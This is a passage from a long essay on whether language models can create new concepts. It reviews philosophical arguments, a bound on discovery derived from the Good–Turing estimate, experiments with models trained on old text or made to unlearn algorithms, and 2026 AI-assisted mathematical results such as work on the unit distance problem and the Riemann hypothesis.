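5. Language models have no physical experience to draw on, so they cannot do this.

Einstein imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates steadily through empty space. When she lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor reaches both at the same moment, so they seem to fall at the same rate. They would also fall at the same rate on Earth if there were no air. In Newton's theory, this happens because the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity pulls on, but the theory doesn't explain why they are equal. Einstein concluded that the physicist in the box really is in a gravitational field.

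The second premise is weaker than it looks. Experiments had confirmed that the two masses were equal to within about one part in a billion. A coincidence that exact is surprising, and a system that prefers shorter theories has a reason to merge the two masses into one. Zahavy answers that simplicity often becomes visible only afterwards. Einstein's route made the mathematics much more complicated before it succeeded, and a system looking for a short theory might have explained the one known anomaly, in Mercury's orbit, with an undiscovered planet, as astronomers did. Zahavy also grants that a model might notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with the constant speed of light, but he considers finding a conflict a much smaller achievement than resolving it.

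The argument depends most on the fifth premise, which has the least support. Zahavy quotes Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but that doesn't show that no one could reach the same idea through words. The thought experiment can be put into words, and an agent can write and run a simulation of the box. Zahavy himself says that the ARC-AGI grid puzzles test one half of the process, the leap from a few examples to a hidden rule. The best models now solve over 90% of these puzzles. That leaves his view that deciding what to imagine takes something like bodily experience. He proposes giving AI systems world models, simulated environments in which they can act and see what happens.

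Zahavy calls language models "structurally incapable" of the jump, but one historical case cannot show that no setting of the weights would produce it. At most, the case suggests that training on text leaves something out. If a model trained only on text from before relativity proposed a principle like Einstein's without hints, that would refute him, and researchers have begun to test whether a model can do this. If only systems with world models managed it, that would support him. New concepts in mathematics would be weaker evidence, since he restricts his proposal to the physical sciences.

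### Benson-Tilsen: using concepts is not creating them

Benson-Tilsen's argument does not depend on physics or on the body. In a 2025 debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, distinguishes copying an idea from gaining it "originarily", which means being the source of one's own grasp of it. Children, he says, largely work out for themselves what a chair is and then attach the word to it. The idea need not be new to history, so his distinction resembles Boden's notion of an idea that is new to the person. He argues that:

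1. General intelligence requires gaining ideas in this way.
2. Language models get most of their concepts from text by people who already had them.
3. Text contains the finished ideas but little of the process that led to them, such as false starts and discarded combinations, so training on it does not teach that process.
4. A model could therefore use existing concepts very well without being able to create any.
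5. Good performance with existing concepts is therefore weak evidence of the power to create them.

The conclusion is about evidence and does not rule out that models can create concepts. Suppose someone thinks a model has a 10% chance of being able to create concepts, and expects it to pass a set of university exams with 95% probability if it has that ability and 80% if it doesn't. If the model passes, they should raise their 10% estimate to only about 12%. Benson-Tilsen thinks many people skip half of this reasoning, a mistake he calls the "missing update". When a model does something that seemed to need general intelligence, they raise their estimate of the model's intelligence but don't lower their estimate of how much intelligence the task needs.

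Demski answered that reinforcement learning changes the second and third premises, because a model that practises proving theorems is trained on its own failures as well as its successes, and at some point can improve only by inventing abstractions for the problem at hand. The merged steps that Abdulsalam and colleagues' model learned during reinforcement learning give this argument some support, but they were a useful shortcut within fixed rules, far from a concept like the matrix.

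Demski also cited an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the code for it. Benson-Tilsen replied that the model had only attached a label to something it could already represent. Demski thought this was like a god-of-the-gaps argument, in which the essential ability is always whatever models have not yet done.

Benson-Tilsen has said he would be much more worried if a model produced concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate, in a field that needs them. He expects a few partial successes before then and would not treat them as strong evidence. This makes his argument testable, although people could dispute what counts as "as good as". *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* defines AGI as AI that has very large effects on the world in the way humanity does, by working out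 how to work things out. AGI in this sense needs conceptual innovation almost by definition. If AGI instead means matching people across nearly all cognitive work, the claim that it needs conceptual innovation requires a separate argument.

### How much probability is left for unseen truths?

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) try to calculate how often a model will state a truth that its training data did not contain. They build on the Good–Turing estimate, a way of judging how much a sample has missed.

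Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 50 of them are the only one of their species on her list. To estimate the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species, she can check whether each recorded bird would have been new to her if she had seen it last. Only those 50 would have been, because every other bird shares its species with another on the list, so the estimate is 50/1,000, or 5%.

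Here the birds are statements in the training data, and a monofact is a fact that appears there exactly once. The monofact rate μ is the number of monofacts divided by the number of documents. It estimates the missing mass, the total probability of true statements absent from the training data.

A calibrated model, whose probabilities match the real frequencies on average, gives unseen statements about this much probability. In 2024 Kalai and Vempala used this to show that calibrated models must sometimes state falsehoods. They assumed that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that nothing makes one unseen statement more plausible than another, so a model could hardly ever discover anything. Uzunoglu and colleagues replace the second assumption. They add a frontier of unseen statements that the training data makes plausible without settling, each with a probability between α and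 β of being true. Leaving out small correction terms, they prove that

α(1 − ρ)(μ − c) ≤ expected probability of a discovery ≤ β(μ + c),

where c is the calibration error and ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. With μ at 5%, no calibration error, α at 0.1, β at 0.5 and ρ at 0.5, between 0.25% and 2.5% of the model's statements would be discoveries. Discoveries also come with errors. If every frontier statement has a 10% chance of being true, the model will state nine falsehoods from the frontier for each discovery.

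To test the theory, the researchers trained two open models, of 12 and 20 billion weights, to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. The test materials first appeared in a database after the training data ended. In a second task, the models had to find the single edit to a DNA sequence that would give it a specified activity. The models found the right answer more often when the monofact rate in training was higher. More reasoning raised the success rate but did not remove the trend. The trend also held when every training set covered the same number of chemical systems (sets of elements such as hydrogen and oxygen), so variety alone did not cause it. It disappeared when the models trained on the same data three or five times, which made them less well calibrated, as the theory predicts.

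The experiments test the formula less closely than they seem to. Good–Turing requires a random sample, but the researchers chose training sets to have particular monofact rates. In the materials task, they also counted chemical systems that appeared once instead of facts that appeared once, which is a looser measure. The results are good evidence that training on many rare cases helps a model find new ones, but weaker evidence for any numerical limit.

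### Does the bound cover a model that checks its work?

The theorem assumes that each document contains one statement, that the training data contains no falsehoods, and that the model produces statements without a prompt. It applies to any fixed way of producing statements, including one that reasons first. If a reasoning system stated a new truth half the time when μ is 5%, its calibration error would be at least 45 percentage points, because it would state new truths far more often than they occur in the documents. But a large c raises the upper limit, so the theorem does not rule out such a system.

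Checking a model's proposals changes the figures further. Suppose 1% of the proposals are true, and a checker accepts every true one and 0.1% of the false ones. About 91% of the accepted proposals are true. If the checker runs a laboratory experiment, its results add information that was not in the training data, so β no longer limits the outcome. In mathematics the limit hardly applies. Uzunoglu and colleagues treat a statement as obvious if the training data already determines that it is true. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from familiar axioms, so by this definition it was obvious during the 350 years mathematicians spent trying to prove it.

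The bound also barely applies to concepts, because it divides statements into true and false, and a definition is neither. Cayley's definition of matrix multiplication was useful, but the theory does not measure usefulness. In Boden's terms, the theory describes exploration.

No observation could refute the theorem where its assumptions hold. The broader claim, that monofacts drive discovery, would be wrong if well-calibrated models made no more discoveries at higher monofact rates. It would matter less in practice if models trained on few rare cases could make as many discoveries as models trained on more, once they could test their proposals.

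### Human breakthroughs had antecedents too

All three arguments make human innovation look more sudden than it usually is. Zahavy's own history of relativity includes many predecessors. Henri Poincaré had already used the variable that Einstein interpreted as real time, but called it fictitious. Ernst Mach had influenced Einstein's view of motion, Grossmann supplied the geometry, and Max von Laue supplied the quantity that describes matter and energy in the final equations. If a historian can trace every part of a breakthrough to an earlier source, building on training data does not set a model apart from people.

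The objection makes the gap between people and models look more like a difference in selecting ideas and persisting with them than a power that people have and models lack entirely. It does not show that models can do what Einstein did. Other physicists had access to much the same material, and countless ways of combining it would have led nowhere. But to support a difference in kind, a sceptic would have to identify a step in some human discovery that no combination or reinterpretation of earlier ideas could explain.

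### What search can find

A system that generates and tests many candidates does not need to guess well, because enough attempts can make up for a tiny chance of success on each. Boden describes a team at the University of Sussex that tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, in real hardware through random variation and selection. They ended up with a primitive radio receiver that picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor. Nobody had given the program the idea of a radio. The example also partly supports Zahavy, because the surprising result depended on contact with the physical world.

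The hard part of developing new concepts is testing whether they are useful. A proof checker can establish that a proof is correct, but not that a definition is worth having. One could score a definition by how much it shortens known proofs, but that score would miss later uses. Some of the most important uses of matrices, for example, were in quantum mechanics, which did not exist when Cayley developed matrix algebra.

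By 1913 Einstein had demanding requirements for his equations, including that they give Newton's results when gravity is weak. He and Grossmann wrongly concluded that a nearly correct candidate failed this requirement, and lost two years. Zahavy thinks current systems could in principle find such an error by trying different sets of assumptions. But Einstein also had to come up with most of the requirements. Search is therefore a stronger reply when people already know what would count as success than when the innovation changes it.

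### When the criterion moves

Benson-Tilsen said that he would find it surprising and alarming if mathematicians began taking many new concepts from models' reasoning and building on them. He added that he might then conclude that finding such concepts takes less general intelligence than he had thought. This is consistent with his "missing update" argument. It can be reasonable to conclude from a success that a task was easier than it seemed, but if he drew that conclusion from every success, no success could count against his view.

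Successes are also hard to interpret. *The Refutability Gap* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot search the training data to check whether a result is new, and that developers often leave out failed attempts and the conversations in which people guided the model. In a fair test, the testers would decide beforehand who will judge the concept and how other researchers must use it for it to count. They would also publish the full transcript and every failed attempt.

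## Tests that hide a discovery from the model

A modern language model can explain general relativity, but only after training on thousands of explanations by people who already understood it. To test whether a model could form such an idea itself, researchers have to hide the idea from it. They have tried keeping the idea out of the training data, making the model forget it, and disguising it. The models mostly failed, but they were far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and none of the methods hides a discovery cleanly.

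### Hassabis's 1911 test

In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would count success as AGI. Failure would show much less, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 also failed to find it. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposed a similar test for scientific breakthroughs in general.

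The cutoff year also matters. Einstein connected gravity with acceleration in 1907, and in 1911 he used the connection to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model with a 1911 cutoff could have read the idea that Zahavy considers out of reach for language models, and would only have to add the curved geometry and the equations. A 1906 cutoff would hide that idea too.

Hassabis has also described a version of the test in which a model trained on text up to 1901 has to discover special relativity, according to Huxiu's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026). Special relativity is a better target for a small model because its central equations need little more than school algebra. The essay predicts that the model would still fail, because it would get its standards of what is reasonable from the old physics it had read. But Einstein learned the same physics, so the argument is incomplete without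 a reason why training would restrict a model more than education restricts a person.

### Three models trained on old text

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to arrive at quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Hla described to the model phenomena such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and gave it Einstein's thought experiment about a closed lift. The model once answered that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but did not develop the thought. It mostly imitated the language of old physics books without working out how the phenomena were related.

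That one good answer is weak evidence of invention. Newton had already described light as a stream of particles, so the idea was available in old books. Einstein's new contribution was a testable rule for the energy of each quantum. The lift prompt also gave away much of general relativity by putting gravity and acceleration side by side. The model failed even with this help, which suggests that it was too weak for the task.

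A comparison by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) supports this. They gave base models multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, on which guessing scores about 25%. They call Hla's model GPT-1900.

| Model | Weights | Training text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 3.3 billion | Before 1900 | 37% | 24% |
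| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1700 to 1913 | 43% | 28% |
| talkie | 13 billion | Before 1931 | 56% | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | Modern | 77% | 52% |

A model that does no better than guessing on the harder school questions was unlikely to discover relativity. The modern wording of such tests puts models trained on old text at some disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a separate test of everyday common sense in the prose of around 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. But style alone is unlikely to explain the gaps in the table.

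Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, whose 1913 cutoff is the closest of the three to the one Hassabis proposed. They name his test as a use for such models, but their experiments measure general ability and whether knowledge from after the cutoff has leaked in. The training text would also prepare the model poorly for the test. It is in English, but Einstein and his closest predecessors published mostly in German, French and Italian. About 98% of it comes from one collection of library books, and only 0.13% comes from Royal Society papers.

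The third model, talkie, comes from Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*. With a cutoff at the end of 1930, it is too late for relativity, but they suggest testing it on later inventions such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter, patented in 1935, and Alan Turing's theoretical computer of 1936. So far they have measured how much the future surprises it, using nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events and the formula

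surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes.

Talkie assigns lower probability to descriptions of events after 1930 than to descriptions of earlier ones, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s. This is a useful check on its training cutoff, but predicting an event someone else describes is much easier than inventing something.

### Bad scans and leaks from the future

All these models were trained on text scanned from paper, and scanning errors hurt their performance. Levine and colleagues found that, with equal computing power, a model trained on text produced by ordinary text-recognition software achieved only 30% of the performance of one trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer recognition software that uses AI makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

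Other modern facts get into the training data through wrong dates, or through introductions and footnotes that editors added later. Talkie correctly names Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a series that began before 1913, whose later volumes carried the first volume's date. Scientific journals also run for many years, so the same mistake could let in a volume from the 1920s that explains relativity.

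Such leaks are hard to rule out. Luo and colleagues asked TypewriterLM about events before and after the cutoff. It gave the right year and a correct explanation for only 0.1% of the later events, but also for only 6% of the earlier ones. The test therefore misses most of what the model has read, and it might miss most leaks too.

Modern knowledge can also leak into a model when it is taught to answer questions. Claude models graded talkie's answers and took part in its practice conversations. Hla's model learned from answers that modern models wrote freely. Luo and colleagues were stricter, and let TypewriterLM learn only from answers whose words came from an old source passage or a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

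These models may have failed because they are small or because their training text was badly scanned. Leaks and hints matter less here, since they would help a model succeed. DeepSeek trained its base model on about 57 times as many tokens as talkie's 260 billion, and 274 times as many as the 54 billion in TypewriterLM's collection.

### Learning Python without knowing about computers

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on pre-1931 text could learn to program from examples. They used HumanEval, a set of small Python exercises, and gave each model 100 attempts per exercise, with other Python functions in its context window as examples. The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web pages, which include code. The old-text models' scores rose slowly with model size.

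Every correct solution was a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In one exercise, Talkie saw a function that moves each letter five places forward in the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f", and had to write the function that reverses it. It copied the function's one line of code and changed the plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copies code with small random changes could also find the minus sign by luck in 100 attempts.

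This resembles Byrnes's proposed test with a linear algebra textbook, and the result fits his prediction that the model would not get far. But a handful of examples is much less than a textbook, and a small model with no training in long reasoning would probably have struggled even if he is wrong.

### Making a model forget an algorithm

Training a large model from scratch without one idea is expensive, so Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried to remove the idea after training, a process called unlearning. They chose 20 well-known algorithms and three models with 4 to 12 billion weights. For each algorithm, they used reinforcement learning to reward a model for readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm, while also training it on ordinary mathematics and code to protect its other skills. Afterwards, between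 90% and 96% of the models' answers to questions about the algorithms revealed nothing about them.

The models then got a programming task that required the lost algorithm, such as inventing a way to find the shortest routes from one point in a network of N points in about N² steps. A program tested each solution and rejected any that was too slow. After a failed attempt, the same model acted as a critic and tried to explain the failure before trying again. Each model had 128 attempts per algorithm at each level of help.

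| Help in the prompt | Algorithms that at least one model first recovered at this level |
|---|---|
| None | Kadane, DAG, Gray, BFS, Euclidean, Huffman, Union-Find, Floyd–Warshall, Dijkstra, Bellman–Ford, Prim |
| A general hint | Moore Vote, KMP, Manacher, Stoer–Wagner, Pollard's Rho |
| Step-by-step description | Hierholzer, Hungarian, inverse Burrows–Wheeler, Strassen |

Most of the algorithms that the models rediscovered without help were the simpler ones. Moore's voting method is an exception, because it is very short and easy to follow once explained, but none of the models rediscovered it unaided. It finds the item that makes up more than half of a list by keeping one candidate and a counter. A matching item adds one to the counter, a different item subtracts one, and when the counter is at zero the next item becomes the candidate. In the list A, B, A, C, A, the B cancels the first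 A, the C cancels the second, and the last A is left as the winner.

Strassen's algorithm multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of the standard eight. Volker Strassen published it in 1969, more than a century after Cayley defined matrix multiplication, so most mathematicians would have failed this test too. The study does not compare models with humans on any of the algorithms.

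With more computing, the models succeeded more often but did not recover more algorithms. Qwen3-4B-Thinking succeeded in 21% of attempts without a critic, 30% with itself as critic and 37% with the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash as critic, but it recovered ten algorithms in each case. Without a critic, the models wrote less and less after each failure and sometimes attributed the failures to the testing software. Starting again seems to have helped more than revising, probably because a model rarely abandoned its first approach.

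### Did the models forget too much or too little?

Zhao, Luo and colleagues treat the success rate as a rough upper limit on what the models could invent, because some knowledge of each algorithm probably survived unlearning. For Dijkstra's algorithm, 28% of Qwen3-4B-Thinking's answers still revealed some knowledge after unlearning. The model then recovered the algorithm in 56% of attempts, but it may have remembered it in some of them rather than inventing it.

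But unlearning can also make a model worse at inventing. The training rewarded models for avoiding certain ideas, so a model may avoid an idea even when it would otherwise have thought of it independently. If so, the success rate is not an upper limit. Unlearning can damage a model's general abilities too. Gemma-4-12B scored 82% on the 2025 AIME competition before unlearning, but 53% after forgetting the Hungarian algorithm and 46% after forgetting the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform.

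Damage from unlearning does not explain every failure. After unlearning the Burrows–Wheeler method, Qwen3-4B-Thinking still scored 79% on AIME, close to its original 81%. It never recovered the method without help or from a general hint, but it succeeded every time with a step-by-step description, so it could write the program and lacked only the idea. Its failure with Strassen's algorithm is uninformative because it had also failed every time without hints before unlearning.

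In a separate experiment, the researchers stopped the models from writing the tokens that begin algorithms' names, without changing the weights. Average success across four models fell by 23 percentage points. Sometimes a model succeeded without the name. One described Dijkstra's method in plain words and programmed it correctly, but when it couldn't write "Stoer–Wagner", it wrote a simpler program that solved the wrong problem.

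This suggests that names help models retrieve what they have learned, but the block was imprecise. For Dijkstra's algorithm in one model, it covered 42 tokens, including the single letters "d" and "f", which programmers often use as variable names. Average AIME scores also fell by six points. Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion weights, still produced all 20 algorithms at least once. The block had not removed anything these models had learned, so this result shows only that they depended less on the names.

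### Theories without their names

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an October experiment in which a 20-billion-weight model only had to recognise a new idea. The model read two rival explanations and had to pick the one that reinterpreted the existing theory. One pair set Einstein's relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's account, which kept an undetectable substance called the aether. The experiment used three historical cases and two invented ones, with twelve trials each, and guessing would score 50%.

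| Case | Names given | Names hidden, statistics given | Names and statistics hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or the aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All cases | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The statistics described how well each explanation fitted the data. The paper concludes that on these cases the model seemed to be remembering the right answer rather than judging the theories. The exception was special relativity, the target of Hassabis's 1901 version. Hiding the names did not disguise it, because its formula contains the factor 1/√(1 − v²), which is recognisable whatever letters are used.

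Memory does not explain the results on the invented cases well. The model could not have read about these cases, yet it scored 83% with the names and 25% without them. Meaningful names seem to have helped it understand the problem, just as a physicist would find it easier to compare two theories with their usual terms than with arbitrary labels. There were also only five cases, so the repeated trials add less evidence than their number suggests. The result is a good reason not to treat a model's account of a famous discovery as scientific judgment, but it doesn't show that the model lacks such judgment.

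In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues take a similar approach to harder tasks. They rewrite landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions.

### What would settle the question

A decisive version of Hassabis's test would need a model that reasons as well as the leading models of 2026 but has read nothing written after the cutoff. Researchers would first confirm its ability on old examination problems kept out of its training. They would then give it only a difficulty that physicists of the time recognised, such as the conflict between Newton's gravity, which acts instantly, and special relativity, which allows no signal to travel faster than light. In Benrimoh and colleagues' version, a system can also request experiments that were possible at the time.

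Success is fairly easy to define in advance for general relativity, because the theory accounts for the previously unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit, 43 seconds of arc per century, without any adjustable number. It also predicts that starlight bends twice as much as Einstein calculated in 1911, so a model that repeated his earlier paper would get the wrong answer.

The test should also include easier discoveries from the same years, especially ones that several people made independently. If a model made those but never found anything like relativity, that would support the view that large conceptual jumps are a separate problem. If it made none of them, it might just be bad at physics. If it made several unrelated discoveries, with no sign that the answers had leaked, that would be strong evidence against the claim that models cannot form new concepts.

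The main obstacle is the shortage of old text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. An earlier cutoff would leave less text. Developers could make up part of the shortage with algebra and geometry problems that a program generates and checks, since these contain no later physics and would allow the kind of reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used. Nobody knows whether this would be enough. More text also creates more chances for later knowledge to leak in, and someone would have to pay for a very large model without information about the modern world.

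Testing models in simulated worlds avoids the shortage of old text. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds with hidden laws. If the designers invent the laws, no training data can contain them, so a full-scale modern model could take the test. Zhang Jiaxin describes a related experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues, who gave a specialised model of orbits many simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model produced different laws of gravity for different systems, all of them wrong. The same test would be more informative with a leading reasoning model that could run its own calculations. The designers would also have to avoid laws that a model could find by trying familiar formulas, as BACON did with Kepler's.

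Another approach tests whether a system can find good questions. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) generated research questions from astronomy papers published before various dates, then checked what astronomers went on to study. A search program that used no language model found worthwhile questions at every date, and scored higher on one main measure than a language model simply prompted for questions. The researchers tried only one way of prompting one family of models, and say their results cannot show that language models are unable to originate scientific questions.

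## What AI discoveries in mathematics and science show about new ideas

Tests that hide a past discovery from a model have to use weak models, but researchers can give open problems to their strongest models. In 2026, such models settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics. This refutes the most sweeping claims that language models cannot have new ideas, but it is less clear that any of the solutions contains a new concept.

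### Cole Wyeth's challenge

In February 2025 the AI researcher Cole Wyeth wrote that language models "have never done anything important". He argued that they had memorised more than any human could, yet had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and made no new connection in any science. *How much has discovery accelerated?* quotes Dwarkesh Patel making nearly the same complaint that April.

When Demski asked readers for counterexamples, most of the answers were open to dispute. Google DeepMind's FunSearch had found a large solution to a puzzle about points in eight dimensions, but only by having a language model write millions of programs and keeping the best. Google's AI co-scientist had proposed five hypotheses about a problem in microbiology, including one that a laboratory had confirmed but not yet published. A reader then found a report that the laboratory had published a related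 finding and given it to the system.

In the same discussion, Wyeth said that a proof of any open conjecture would count, as long as nobody had constructed the conjecture for that purpose. He also said that the standard was "conceptual knowledge production". These standards differ, since a model might prove an open conjecture using only existing concepts.

### From small problems to famous ones

Two amateurs met the first standard in January 2026. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, and Liam Price, who had dropped out of college, used GPT-5.2 Pro to answer a question from Paul Erdős about when certain numbers divide others. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left thousands of questions, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists many of them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that the pair's previous result had not been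 new, because Erdős had answered that question himself in 1977. They had also learned not to tell the model that a problem was unsolved, because it made little progress when they did. As with Sotala's sliding puzzle, the model had an ability that it did not use without help.

Most of the larger results came from OpenAI and Anthropic, often from models they had not released. The table gives the best known.

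| 2026 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| May | How many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart? (unit distance problem) | Far more than Erdős conjectured |
| August | Can shuffles of finite sets imitate every infinite group of symmetries? (sofic groups) | No |
| September | Can the speed of a smoothly flowing fluid become infinite in a finite time? (Navier–Stokes problem) | Yes, if a smooth outside force acts on it |
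| October | Does finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero take about n² steps? (3SUM hypothesis) | No, slightly fewer are enough |
| November | Does the number of primes always stay close to its expected value? (Riemann hypothesis) | Yes |
| November | Can a reasonably short series of additions and multiplications compute the permanent of a matrix? (VP versus VNP) | No |

In August, OpenAI announced ten results by its Astra model, including answers to three more of Erdős's questions. In October, it released 372 papers, which *Has the kingdom of mathematics fallen?* (Boykey Sidley, 2026) describes as more than 300 full or partial solutions.

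An internal Anthropic model produced the 3SUM result, and two computer scientists, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, then simplified and strengthened the proof. They reduced the exponent in the running time from 2 to 1.9992, which saves about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers, ignoring constant factors. The result matters because computer scientists had used the old assumption to argue that many other problems have no faster solution either.

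The permanent and the determinant of a table differ only in signs. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. The determinant of an n × n table can be computed in about n³ steps, but Anthropic and then OpenAI proved in November that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

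Such lists leave out the failures. In a DeepMind experiment described by Quanta Magazine, an agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars per problem. Until November, a sceptic could suspect that AI had solved only those famous problems that happened to suit it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argues that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis removes this suspicion, because people had named that problem for decades as the one to watch. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his argument and adds that forecasters had expected a solution in about 2035.

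### Old tools in a new place

The unit distance problem is to arrange n points so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) revisit two observations by Erdős. Two circles of radius 1 cross at most twice, so any two points have at most two common neighbours at distance 1. The number of pairs one unit apart therefore cannot grow faster than n√n.

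He also observed that a square grid gives surprisingly many pairs at distance 1. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, a point away from the edge has 12 others at distance 1, because 25 equals 5² + 0² and also 3² + 4². With a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, because 65 equals 1² + 8² and also 4² + 7². In the best such grids, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every fixed c above 0, the number of pairs stays below n¹⁺ᶜ once n is large enough. OpenAI's model found arrangements with more than n¹⁺ᶜ pairs for some fixed c above 0.

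Bloom had put the problem on a list of the ten most important Erdős problems a month before the solution. The model supplied the key idea of building the arrangement with algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the whole numbers. Nobody had successfully applied that field to this problem before. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the result the first by an AI working on its own that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

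The experts admire a new use of old concepts. MAA's *AI solves an 80 year old Erdos problem*, by a former coauthor of Erdős, attributes the success to known approaches, a willingness to suppose that Erdős was wrong, and persistence. Gowers has pointed out that the model relied on difficult mathematics by humans, but he would not credit any human with the solution. Even the link to number theory was not wholly new, because Erdős's own grids already used some number theory. For example, the number of ways to write 65 as a sum of two squares depends on its factors, 5 and 13.

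In Boden's terms this is combination and exploration, but other people could build on it. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon used related techniques to disprove a version of the sum-product conjecture, which said that adding and multiplying pairs of numbers from any large set must give a great many different sums or a great many different products. For example, the set {1, 2, 3, 4} gives 7 sums and 9 products, while {1, 2, 4, 8} gives 10 sums and 7 products. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers with fewer of both than the conjecture allows.

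### A force on a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f.

Here p is pressure, ν is viscosity (the fluid's internal friction) and f is an outside force. The second term can make the motion amplify itself, while the viscosity term smooths it out. A simpler equation shows how a speed can become infinite. If a speed u starts at 1 and grows at the rate u², then u = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. Adding friction of 2u changes the rate to u² − 2u, which is negative at the start, so the speed falls toward zero instead. Mathematicians wanted to know whether viscosity always prevents the speed from becoming infinite in a three-dimensional fluid. OpenAI's model proved that it does not if a smooth outside force is allowed. The case without a force is still open.

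This result owes more to human ideas. In the days before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a similar result with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic for Euler's equations, which leave out viscosity. Buckmaster also accused OpenAI of misconduct, and OpenAI's account of events differs from his. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, says all agree that both groups' work built on an approach by two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, though he doesn't try to settle the dispute. He puts OpenAI's computing costs at $15 million or more. A week after the announcement, he thought that probably nobody had read and understood the 166-page solution.

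In this case humans had chosen the problem, pioneered the approach and shown that it was promising. The model carried the approach through a very long argument, which is impressive but is little evidence of originality. The same standard would also count against people, though. Buckmaster gave Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa considerable credit for his own result, and nobody concludes that he had no ideas. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, sees that credit as support for treating a model's discoveries as a communal achievement of mathematics that mathematicians can take pride in.

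### The Riemann hypothesis

Primes become rarer among larger numbers in a predictable way. A standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error at a million is below 550, and that in general the error grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals 0), which determine how the primes are spread. The hypothesis is that all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true", and that all of these are now theorems.

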